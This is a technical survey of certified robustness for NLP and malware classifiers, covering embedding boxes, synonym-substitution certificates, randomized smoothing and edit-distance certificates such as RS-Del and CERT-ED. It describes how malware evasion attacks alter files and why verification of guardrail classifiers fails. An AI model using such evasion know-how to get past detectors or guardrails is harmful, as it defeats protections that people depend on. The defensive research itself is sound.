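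Rotating a box removes some of the excess volume with little computation. Suppose that, in two dimensions, several embeddings lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A box with sides parallel to the axes has area 1 and is mostly empty, while a box turned by 45 degrees can be a thin strip along the diagonal. Casadio and colleagues rotate all their boxes. They use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most, rotate the data so that these directions become the axes, and take the minimum and maximum along each new axis.

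In these results, a region's shape affects how easily it can be verified, apart from its size. For the robot questions, the boxes around word edits have almost the same average volume as the larger cubes, but Marabou verified 11.69% of the boxes and 1.79% of the cubes. The medical boxes, drawn around rewrites from the text generator Polyjuice, are on average about 200 times as large as the cubes and are still easier to verify.

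The gain in coverage is less certain. The medical boxes contain 28.74% of the altered sentences, about the same share as the cubes. The robot boxes contain 47.67%, compared with 38.47% for the cubes, but more than half of the kinds of edit in that test are the word-level edits that also defined the boxes. Some test sentences were probably identical to sentences the boxes had been drawn around.

### Training inside the boxes

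Most boxes around robot questions still failed, so Casadio and colleagues trained the classifier on them. They adapted Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training so that the search stays inside the box and takes larger steps along its longer sides. For comparison, they ran the same training in plain cubes and also tried adding reworded sentences to the training data. Marabou then proved these shares of the boxes:

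| Training | Robot questions, boxes around word edits | Medical queries, boxes around Polyjuice rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Rewordings added to the data | 11.30% | 38.22% |
| Worst points in cubes of radius 0.05 | 41.93% | 66.22% |
| Worst points in the boxes | 45.12% | 82.24% |

Adding rewordings to the training data did not improve the result on the robot questions and made the medical result much worse. The classifier was trained on more sentences, but not on the points between their embeddings, which the proof also has to cover.

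Casadio and colleagues conclude that using knowledge of meaning to shape the boxes was key. The medical column supports this conclusion, but for the robot questions, training in cubes that ignore meaning brought nearly all of the gain. The two methods were also within a few points of each other on the medical boxes drawn around typing errors. Searching a region of about the right size seems to matter more consistently than its shape. Both methods lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point.

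### Rewordings that change the meaning

A box built around rewordings of a sentence is reliable only if the rewordings keep the sentence's meaning. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues added rephrasings by Vicuna, an open chatbot. It rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. Casadio and colleagues use the pair to illustrate how a verified region can contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. If the rephrasing helps to define the box, the box must contain it, and the proof then guarantees that the classifier will treat it as a question about being a robot.

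The embedding error is the percentage of regions that contain at least one sentence from the other class. It was at most 0.09% (three of 3,400 regions) for the robot questions and zero for the medical queries. One of the sentences from the other class was "You a chump", an edit of "Are you a chump?" that differs from "You a robot" by one word.

These figures are reassuring about only one kind of mistake, because the test sentences for the embedding error are edits of sentences from the other class. If Vicuna rephrases a robot question so that it is no longer one, the rephrasing keeps its original label and never counts as an error. Two annotators judged that 20% and 24% of a sample of 50 Vicuna rephrasings of robot questions no longer deserved the label, although they often disagreed about which ones. For medical queries the figures were 4% and 0%, with more cases marked unsure.

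Marabou proved 70.61% of the medical boxes, and the proved boxes contained 70.05% of the 15,530 rewordings. The boxes and the count appear to use the same rewordings. If so, the second figure follows almost automatically from the first and is little evidence about phrasings that the generators did not produce. The robot questions show the same pattern at a lower level, with 15.92% of boxes proved and 19.00% of rewordings inside them.

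The gap also makes a failed proof hard to interpret. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied rotated boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content. They built three classifiers, on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around the internal vectors of 10,000 toxic texts. They checked only the last step, a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. The worst point in a box for this sum is a corner, which they could compute directly. Every box failed the check for all three classifiers.

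Kezins and colleagues call these failures safety holes, but they also say that no one can turn the failing point back into a prompt, so a hole may not correspond to any actual prompt. Their fidelity test suggests a further explanation for the failures. Dozens of the 100 harmless test texts fell inside the single box for GPT-2, and a classifier that labels those texts correctly must fail a check that requires the answer "harmful" everywhere in the box.

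### What robustness borrowed from vision leaves out

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers adopted the definition of robustness used for images without asking whether it suits language. Part of their argument concerns the embedding gap in word vectors. A misclassified vector that doesn't correspond to any word can stop a certified region from growing, even if every real word beyond it is classified correctly.

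They also object to the vectors that remain once the meaningless ones are discarded. Swapping nearby words can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice" but never into "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses the same judgement. Many embeddings place words together when they occur in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. Training a model to ignore that swap would teach it to ignore the sentiment.

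Some certificates of this type are still useful despite the gap. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) found some film reviews for which the certified radius was larger than the whole embedding space. Such a certificate covers replacing a word with any other word in the vocabulary, but not inserting or deleting words.

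As an alternative, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define semantic robustness relative to a linguistic rule, for example negating a sentence. If a model scores p on the ordinary task and p′ on sentences S′ that the rule generates, it is semantically robust when

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[p'] \ \ge\ p - \tau$$

for a small tolerance τ. The correct answer may change under the rule, and the model has to change with it.

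La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compared small sentiment classifiers with versions trained using interval bounds, on sentences with negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. Fully connected networks got 40% of the negated sentences right after ordinary training, and 39% or 42% after interval training, depending on the radius. On mixed sentiment, interval training lowered the same networks' accuracy from 47% to under 30%. Convolutional networks improved on negation, from 38% to at best 50%, no better than guessing. The radii were at most 0.01 in a space about 3.17 across, so this training was unlikely to teach the networks much about negation. BERT, with no robustness training, got 79% of the negated sentences right, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that its extensive pre-training was the main reason.

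Boxes around rewordings address a fair part of this criticism. A sentence embedding has the same size whatever the length of the sentence, so a box can include rephrasings that share few words with the original. "An enjoyable thriller" can lie inside if the generator writes something like it. The model must still give the right label to every point in the box. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's definition drops this requirement. It averages over generated sentences, so a model can satisfy it while failing on the one sentence that an attacker picks.

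Verifying a box around a sentence embedding still doesn't address the objection about meaning, because a box can only require the label to stay the same. A classifier that answers "medical" to everything would pass on every medical box. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a check that uses two finite lists of edits declared by the user, one that preserves the meaning and one that changes it. The check measures the largest distance that any edit on the first list moves the embedding and the smallest distance that any edit on the second list moves it. With a good encoder, the first distance is smaller than the second, so "The drug isn't approved" should be closer to "The drug is not approved" than "The drug is now approved" is. The check avoids the embedding gap because every item on the lists is a real sentence, but its guarantee doesn't cover sentences the user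 left out.

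## Certificates against synonym substitution

Suppose 20 words in a film review each have eight acceptable synonyms. Counting the original word, each position has nine options, so an attacker can choose among 9^20 versions of the review, about 1.2 × 10^19. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 385 years. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10^31 versions per review, and a maximum of 10^271, for real reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

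Someone could send any of these versions, so the perturbation set has no embedding gap, but its size makes it hard to check. Most certificates therefore bound what each word can contribute and combine the bounds, so the work grows with the number of words and synonyms instead of the number of possible sentences. This usually reintroduces the gap, because the bounds also cover points between word embeddings.

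### A box for each word

Jia and colleagues draw the smallest box around the embeddings of a word and its listed synonyms, much as Casadio and colleagues later did for whole rewordings. Interval bound propagation then passes the boxes through the network. An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows the steps.

| Word | Embedding | Synonym | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly | (0.3, 0.1) | really | (0.1, 0.2) |
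| great | (0.9, 0.3) | superb | (0.5, 0.8) |
| film | (0.2, 0.1) | movie | (0.1, 0.3) |

The network adds the three embeddings to get a pair (s₁, s₂), then computes two hidden values and a score:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ s_1 + s_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ s_2 - s_1), \qquad \text{score} = 2h_1 - h_2$$

A score above zero means a positive review. For "truly great film" the sum is (1.4, 0.5), so h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0 and the score is 1.8.

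The box for "great" and "superb" runs from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.8 in the second. Adding the three boxes gives s₁ between 0.7 and 1.4 and s₂ between 0.5 and 1.3. Then h₁ is at least 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2 and h₂ is at most 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so the score is at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2. The proof fails because this lower bound is negative, even though all eight sentences have positive scores. The lowest score is 1.4, for "really superb movie".

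Part of the loss comes from points that match no word, such as the corner (0.5, 0.3), which combines the first coordinate of "superb" with the second coordinate of "great". The rest comes from the interval arithmetic, which uses s₂ = 0.5 to make h₁ small and s₂ = 1.3 to make h₂ large, although no sentence has both values.

Certified training searches for parameters that make such a proof succeed. For example, if the network multiplied h₁ by 4 instead of 2, the lower bound would be 0.2. Jia and colleagues also trained a layer that transforms each word's embedding before they draw the box, so that synonyms fill their box better. Without that layer, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

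### A limit on the number of changed words

The boxes let the attacker change every word at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allow at most δ changes. They form the convex hull of the original sentence and every version with a single change, then enlarge it by a factor of δ around the original. The enlarged hull contains every sentence with up to δ changes. For example, a sentence with two changes lies midway between the two points reached by doubling each change on its own.

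The program doesn't have to construct the hull. The network's first layer is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so its extreme values over the hull occur at the corners, and the program runs each corner through that layer. From the second layer on, it uses ordinary intervals. Unfortunately, the enlarged corners lie beyond the synonyms and don't correspond to any sentence.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, find a linear function that never exceeds the network's score and then minimise it over the actual words. In the example, h₁ is never below s₁ + s₂ − 1. Over the range that the boxes allow, h₂ is never above the straight line 0.4(s₂ − s₁ + 0.9). Together these give

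$$\text{score} \ \ge\ 2.4\,s_1 + 1.6\,s_2 - 2.36$$

Each word now contributes a fixed amount a(w) to the bound. Replacing "truly" lowers the bound by 0.32, replacing "great" lowers it by 0.16, and replacing "film" raises it by 0.08. Dynamic programming goes through the sentence from left to right and stores B(i, j), the lowest total for the first i words with at most j changes:

$$B(i,j) = \min\Big(B(i-1,j) + a(w_i),\ \ B(i-1,j-1) + \min_{w \in S_i} a(w)\Big)$$

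The first option keeps word i, and the second uses one change to replace it with its worst synonym in the list Sᵢ. For a 200-word review and a limit of three changes, the table has only about 800 entries, because j ranges from 0 to 3.

| Words the attacker may change | Worst real sentence | Boxes | Enlarged hull | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.32 |
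| 3 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 1.32 |

The hull gives an exact bound for one change here, but a worse bound than the boxes for three changes. The linear bound holds up better because a linear function reaches its minimum over a hull at a corner, and the corners it uses are real words.

Convex hulls are also useful in adversarial training, though it gives no guarantee. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, searched the hull of each word's synonyms for the weighted average that raised the loss most. They added a penalty that pushes the search away from blends and towards a single word. The penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, an attack that replaces the most influential words first. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also rose slightly. Training against blends that match no word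 apparently gave limited protection against real substitutions.

### What the early certificates achieved

Jia and colleagues tested their boxes on IMDB and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They attacked the models with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most damaging ones. On SNLI they used a bag-of-words model, which adds up word vectors and ignores word order.

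| Data and model | Training | Correct, unaltered | Correct under genetic attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Random synonyms added to the data | no figure | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Certified | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Certified | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

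After certified training on IMDB, the attack and the proof gave different results on fewer than one review in a hundred. The proofs for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

Huang and colleagues used short sentences from film reviews and allowed at most three changes, so they could check every combination in some of their perturbation sets. When the permitted changes were typing errors, an adversarially trained convolutional network got 74.9% of sentences right under attack, but only 25.8% when they checked every combination. The network with certified training got 73.1% on both tests.

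For synonyms the difference was much smaller. The synonym list came from a paraphrase database and allowed at most 5,136 versions of any sentence, few enough to check them all. Accuracy under this full check was 74.6% after adversarial training and 76.5% after certified training, but certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 81.7%.

A much cruder certificate comes from giving a word and all its synonyms the same embedding, so that no substitution can have any effect. But synonyms form chains, so each group must also include the synonyms of synonyms. Jia and colleagues found that one group would then contain 19,122 of their 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", and rejected the idea because it discards too much information.

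Dong and colleagues tried it on IMDB anyway and got 71.3% accuracy, both with and without an attack. This is only three points below the best network with boxes, and above the 63.0% that Jia and colleagues proved for a recurrent network. Film reviews evidently contain enough other evidence that a classifier can often label them correctly without distinguishing "good" from "bad". The result makes certified figures near 75% on this task look less impressive.

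### Voting over random synonyms

Interval bounds get looser with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT they become too loose to use. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the network's predictions.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace every word at random with a word from its pool of up to 100 similar words, and let the network vote on many such copies. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the copies are drawn from the synonym's pool instead. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of its pool that word i has in common with any of its synonyms. A label's share of the vote can then change by at most

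$$q = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

where the product runs over the words that the attacker may change. The certificate holds if the leading label is more than 2q ahead of the runner-up. It is the masking bound again, with the overlap between pools in place of the probability that a changed word stays hidden.

Suppose an attacker can replace 20 words, and each word's pool overlaps 98% with its substitute's pool. The attack can then shift the vote by up to 33 percentage points, so with two labels the winner needs more than 83% of the votes for the prediction to be certified. At 95% overlap the shift can reach 64 points, and even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify the prediction. Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word of a long review, so nearly all the overlaps have to be 100% for a certificate to be possible.

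Many of them are, because of how the pools are built. Ye and colleagues fill each pool from the words that a chain of synonyms connects to the original word. If the chain reaches fewer than 100 words, all of them share one pool, and swapping one for another doesn't change the noise at all. For these words the method is close to the crude grouping above, except that it picks a random member of the group each time. Larger pools make it closer still, as the results for a convolutional network on IMDB show:

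| Largest pool | Correct, unaltered | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 words | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With pools of 1,000, nearly every correct answer has a certificate, but far fewer answers are correct. The causal-intervention paper similarly criticizes the method for forcing many unrelated words together.

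Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT. Ordinary BERT classified 91% correctly without an attack and 20.1% under attack. On Amazon product reviews, the method certified only 24.92%, but interval bounds certified even fewer, at 14.00%.

Percentages from different papers don't give a reliable ranking of methods. Jia and colleagues' method certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews in their own experiments and 79.74% in experiments by Ye and colleagues, who used a different synonym list. The causal-intervention method certified 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, a collection of business reviews. Its IMDB result was the highest in its comparison but well below the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues reported.

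### Growth bounds in 2025 and 2026

More recent work limits how steeply a network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a growth bound matrix M. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit, over all inputs, on how fast output i changes with input coordinate j. If a synonym shifts the embeddings by δ, then

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \ \le\ \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

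Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss, so the network learns to react less to every coordinate. With this method, one pass over IMDB with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for interval bounds.

The inequality could certify a review if the leading label's margin were larger than the greatest change the inequality allows. Bouri and Saoud don't report how many reviews pass this test. For the BiLSTM, they compute the matrix only for the last step in each direction, but a proof would have to track the effect of a changed word through every step after it. Their main figure, 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, is the accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches combinations of replacements. The same network gets 76.8% under PWWS, an attack that uses a different dictionary.

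The method looks good as an empirical defense. The ordinary BiLSTM classifies 0.3% of reviews correctly under PSO, and the growth bound doesn't lower accuracy on unaltered reviews. The method also raises BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, another synonym attack, from 10.3% to 90.6%.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit T on curvature, meaning how fast the slopes themselves change:

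$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \ \le\ \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

The new term is never negative, so the second inequality always allows at least as much change as the first and cannot give the tighter certified robustness that the paper claims. To get a tighter bound, the first sum would have to use the slope at x instead of the steepest slope anywhere. Penalising curvature may still help in training.

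The reported gains are also doubtful. On Yahoo! Answers, where a model sorts questions into ten topics, the convolutional network gets 63.3% right without an attack and supposedly 90.7% under PSO. The second figure counts only texts that the network classified correctly to begin with. The 2025 paper mentions no such restriction, and its figures for interval bounds are close to those that Jia and colleagues measured on all reviews. If the 2025 figures do cover all texts, the newer method has to be rescaled before the two can be compared:

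| Data and model | 2025 method, under PSO | 2026 method, as reported | 2026 method, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional network | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 60% |

On this reading the 2026 method is worse in all four cases, and the same holds for the other two attacks in the paper.

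*CluCERT* (2025) applies synonym smoothing to large language models. It draws replacements from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and checks them by embedding similarity. It also filters out less informative words and computes the certified radius for the remaining text. A certificate for the original text has to cover this filter too, because a synonym could change which words the filter removes.

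### Whose synonyms?

All these proofs depend on a synonym list, which serves as the threat model. Jia and colleagues adapted theirs from the genetic attack. It allows up to eight nearest neighbours of each word, within a fixed distance, in an embedding space adjusted to push apart antonyms such as "good" and "bad". A language model then removes replacements that make the text much less likely. All replacements must be neighbours of the original word, whereas the genetic attack could replace a replacement, so the meaning could drift further each time.

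The list still includes many substitutions that a reader would reject. In Jia and colleagues' examples of attacks, "badly written" becomes "desperately written", "marred" becomes "tempered", and "I ca n't wait till this comes out" becomes "I could n't wait unless this comes out". Each replacement is close to the original in the embedding. But "tempered" is a much milder criticism than "marred", and a certified classifier has to keep the same prediction when one replaces the other.

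Jia and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that human judges thought the genetic attack's texts kept their original label. However, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that the changes made by two synonym attacks, including the genetic attack, often altered the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. They then used people's judgements of the texts to set stricter similarity thresholds. With these thresholds and a grammar check, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

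In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts from published word-based attacks and concluded that the attacks are impractical where people read the text. This matters for threat models such as spam filtering, where users read what gets through, but less for systems that act on text without a human reader.

So a list can contain words that change the meaning, and the model must then give the same label to sentences whose correct labels differ. The shared group containing "good" and "bad" is the extreme case. This error makes the proof unnecessarily hard and usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so developers may notice it.

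A list can also omit words that an attacker would use, and readers can't tell this from any certified figure. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no listed synonym, so the proof covers only attacks that leave those words unchanged. When Dong and colleagues attacked the same kind of certified convolutional network using PWWS without the language model's filter, accuracy on IMDB fell to 69.5%, below the certified 74.2%. The attack used replacements that the proof didn't cover, so the result doesn't contradict the proof.

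The gap is larger in Bouri and Saoud's comparison. Ye and colleagues had certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, but BERT with their defense classifies 9.5% correctly when attacked with TextFooler. TextFooler chooses its words by different rules, and the two experiments may have run the defense differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to the synonym list. Even a perfect list would miss rephrasings like La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's "an enjoyable thriller".

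A list is nevertheless a better basis for a guarantee than a radius in embedding space, because people can check it. A linguist can read the entries for "marred" and strike out "tempered", and a security team can add the words that spammers actually use. Neither could easily judge a radius of 0.05. The network may need retraining after the list changes, but checking the network again is quick, since 1,000 reviews took five seconds.

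## Certificates against inserted, deleted and changed bytes

Synonym certificates cover substitutions that keep the number of words the same, but a malware author can make a file longer or shorter. A norm measures distance by subtracting one input from the other, position by position, so it can't compare a file of 10,000 bytes with one of 10,001. Padding the shorter file with a zero allows the subtraction, but the result doesn't reflect the size of the edit. Inserting one byte at the front of a file of 10,000 random bytes would shift the rest and change the value at about 9,960 of the 10,000 positions, as many as if the two files were unrelated.

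### Voting over shortened copies

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to edit distance. The method deletes each byte of a file independently with probability p, closes the gaps and gives the shortened copy to a malware detector. It does this for 1,000 copies and returns the majority label. It then uses another 4,000 copies to estimate a lower limit for that label's vote share, at 95% confidence. The detector is MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program, trained here on shortened copies.

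Although the noise only deletes bytes, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. This works because smoothing only has to make the original and altered files produce many of the same copies. Suppose an attacker inserts X into the file ABCD to make ABXCD. Whenever the noise deletes X, the result is a random copy of ABCD, with the same probabilities as if the attacker had done nothing.

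Let μ be the original vote share for "malicious". If the attacker inserts n bytes, the noise removes all of them from a given copy with probability pⁿ. Even if every other copy is classified as benign, the new vote share is at least pⁿμ.

If the attacker deletes n bytes, a copy of the original lacks all n of them with probability pⁿ, and it is then distributed like a copy of the altered file. The other copies contributed at most 1 − pⁿ to μ, so the new share is at least (μ − 1 + pⁿ)/pⁿ. If the vote was unanimous (μ = 1), this bound equals 1, because every copy of the shorter file is also a possible copy of the original.

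If the attacker changes n bytes in place, the same masking argument applies, and the new share is at least μ − (1 − pⁿ). This bound is the lowest of the three.

For mixed edits, Huang and colleagues compare the files through their longest common subsequence, the longest series of bytes that appears in the same order in both. They show that substitutions remain the worst case, so any r edits leave a share of at least

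$$\mu - 1 + p^{\,r}$$

This must be at least one half, which gives the certified radius

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The bound may be looser than necessary. Cohen and colleagues found the exact worst-case classifier for Gaussian noise, but Huang and colleagues considered the same calculation intractable for edit distance.

Suppose the method randomly deletes 99.5% of the bytes and the lower limit for the vote share is 0.98. It deletes all 128 changed bytes with probability 0.995^128 = 0.526, so the vote share stays at or above 0.506. The certified radius is 130 bytes. Checking every file within 128 edits would take more than 10^308 runs of the detector, while this method takes 5,000.

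### The price of 128 bytes

At this deletion rate, Huang and colleagues reached 91% certified accuracy at 128 bytes on Sleipnir2, a collection of malicious and harmless Windows programs. Ordinary accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for MalConv without smoothing.

| Bytes deleted | Correct, unaltered | Median certified radius | Highest possible radius | Bytes left of a 250 KB file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
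| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 25,000 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 7,500 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 2,500 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 | 1,250 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 | 250 |

The median radius is almost at its ceiling in every row, so a better detector would barely increase it. Only a higher deletion rate can, and at 99.9% the detector evidently sees too little. (A 250 KB file is roughly the median in this collection, judging by the reported ratios of radius to file size.)

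Huang and colleagues suspect that malware detection is easy on these data because clues such as file size and byte frequencies survive deletion. Their second collection, VTFeed, comes from a live feed of files submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal. On VTFeed, 99% deletion lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% and gave a median radius of only 68 bytes. The 91% figure may therefore be too high for files that a company actually receives.

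A defender can increase the radius for malware by flagging a file even if far fewer than half of its copies look malicious. With a threshold of 5%, the median radius rose to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for harmless ones, while the error rates hardly changed. The smaller radius for harmless files usually matters little, because few attackers want a harmless program flagged.

### 128 bytes beside published attacks

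Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks and measured how far the altered files were from the originals. The success rates in the table are for Sleipnir2, and those for Disp come from its white-box version.

| Attack | What it alters | Median edit distance | Success, no defense | Success, 97% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Header fields that don't affect the program | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
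| HDOS | Unused bytes of an old header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Disp | Moves pieces of code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Slack | Overwrites unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| GAMMA | Appends sections from harmless programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

A radius of 128 bytes covers the typical changes made by the two header attacks, which almost never succeeded even without a defense. Disp edits 17.2 KB, over 130 times that radius, and GAMMA edits over 16,000 times that radius. To certify against Disp's 17.2 KB with a majority vote, the defender would have to delete about 99.996% of the bytes, leaving about ten bytes of a 250 KB file.

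Subject to the 5% sampling risk, the proof still guarantees that nobody can reverse a certified file's verdict with 128 edits, even with full knowledge of the detector and unlimited computing time. It also covers edits that would break the program. The guarantee is relevant to small, clever changes because, when Huang and colleagues ran a common set of detection rules for the scanner YARA, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

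The proof gives no information beyond the radius, and experiments there gave mixed results. Smoothing made the Slack attack more successful on Sleipnir2 but reduced its success on VTFeed from 96.0% to 43.9%. It had the opposite effects on the GAMMA attack, whose success on VTFeed rose from 76.2% to 100%. These tests used a detector with 97% deletion and a median radius of 22 bytes, not the one that produced the 128-byte result.

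### Many bytes in few places

Malware attacks often put a large block of content in one place. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) exploit this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*. They cut a file into chunks of, say, 512 bytes, classify each chunk separately and take the majority label. The method uses no randomness, so the certificate holds with certainty.

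A patch that overwrites s consecutive bytes touches at most Δ = ⌈s/512⌉ + 1 chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each flipped chunk moves one vote from "malicious" to "harmless", so the verdict is safe if "malicious" leads by at least 2Δ votes. If all 489 chunks of a 250 KB file vote "malicious", the certificate covers any single patch of up to about 124 KB, nearly a thousand times the 128 bytes above.

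The same file has much less protection against scattered changes. Gibert and colleagues count each separate patch, however small, as at least two chunks, so 123 tiny patches exceed the margin. Disp replaces code in many places, so it is harder to cover than one would expect from its 17.2 KB.

Appending content adds new chunks and leaves most old ones unchanged, so Gibert and colleagues require a lead of only Δ votes. This is one vote too few when the file ends partway through a chunk, because the attacker can flip that chunk's vote as well as add new chunks. Content inserted earlier in the file would shift every later chunk boundary. To limit this, they first pad the header and each section to a whole number of chunks, so that an insertion in one section can't shift the next, though it still shifts the bytes after it in the same section.

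With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, ordinary accuracy was 96.1%. Certified accuracy was 93.5% against a patch covering 10% of the file, 62.5% against one covering 40%, and 85.6% against inserted content half the size of the original file. Certified accuracy falls to zero when a patch covers half the file or the inserted content is as large as the original file. GAMMA adds a median of 2.10 MB, far more than the size of most files in Sleipnir2. A different approach is to use a monotone detector, whose score can't fall when an attacker adds content.

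Gibert and colleagues also report that their method withstands attacks much better than RS-Del. Their detector caught 95.8% of 500 malicious files with up to 10,000 bytes added at the end or in unused gaps, while their version of RS-Del caught 73.8%. But that version deleted 3% of the bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted between 90% and 99.9%. At 3% the formula certifies a radius of zero, so the comparison does not test RS-Del as published.

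### From bytes to words

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies random deletion to text, deleting words instead of bytes and using the language model RoBERTa as the classifier. It also extends the proof to more than two labels. The leading label can lose up to 1 − p^r of the vote while the runner-up gains as much, so the lead must exceed 2(1 − p^r).

The median radius was two words for news topics and IMDB reviews, six for spam and one collection of unreliable news, and eight for a second such collection. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on spam but by 5.2 on IMDB, where a single word such as "not" can decide the label. These radii are small, but they cover attacks that the masking and synonym proofs do not. In one example, an attack inserted two words into a spam message whose certificate covered three edits.

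CERT-ED also did better than masking against attacks that replace words or characters. Against Clare, which also inserts words, masking sometimes did better even though its proof doesn't cover insertions. On news topics, masking kept 77.3% accuracy and CERT-ED kept 67.9%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Clare's time limit. Because CERT-ED runs faster, the attack could try about twice as many texts against it within that limit.

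A fixed deletion rate suits only one length of text. Deleting 90% leaves about 23 words of a 230-word email but only two of a 20-word message. AdaptDel, by Huang and colleagues, raises the rate with length so that about the same number of words remains, but never lets the rate fall below a set minimum. A 1,000-word email would then lose 97.7% of its words. By the fixed-rate formula, the highest possible radius would rise from six words at 90% to 29.

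This complicates the proof, because inserting a word also changes the deletion rate. A copy from which the noise has removed the inserted word is not exactly as likely as it was before the insertion, and the ratio of the two probabilities depends on how many words the copy keeps. Huang and colleagues therefore solve a packing problem like the one behind the Gaussian and masking proofs, once for each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

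The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, then the mean certified radius in words. AdaptDel+ chooses a separate number of words to keep for each range of text lengths.

| Data | No smoothing | Fixed rate, 90% | AdaptDel, minimum 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five ratings | 69.3% | 58.6%; 0.75 | 57.0%; 0.99 | 56.2%; 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3%; 2.35 | 88.0%; 2.86 | 88.1%; 2.77 |
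| SpamAssassin emails | 98.0% | 97.8%; 5.03 | 97.7%; 6.25 | 96.9%; 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%; 4.94 | 97.9%; 5.65 | 95.1%; 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts a certificate covers. Each additional edit multiplies that number by millions, since an attacker can choose among about 50,000 words at every position. The mean radius, however, grows by a factor of 2.5 at most.

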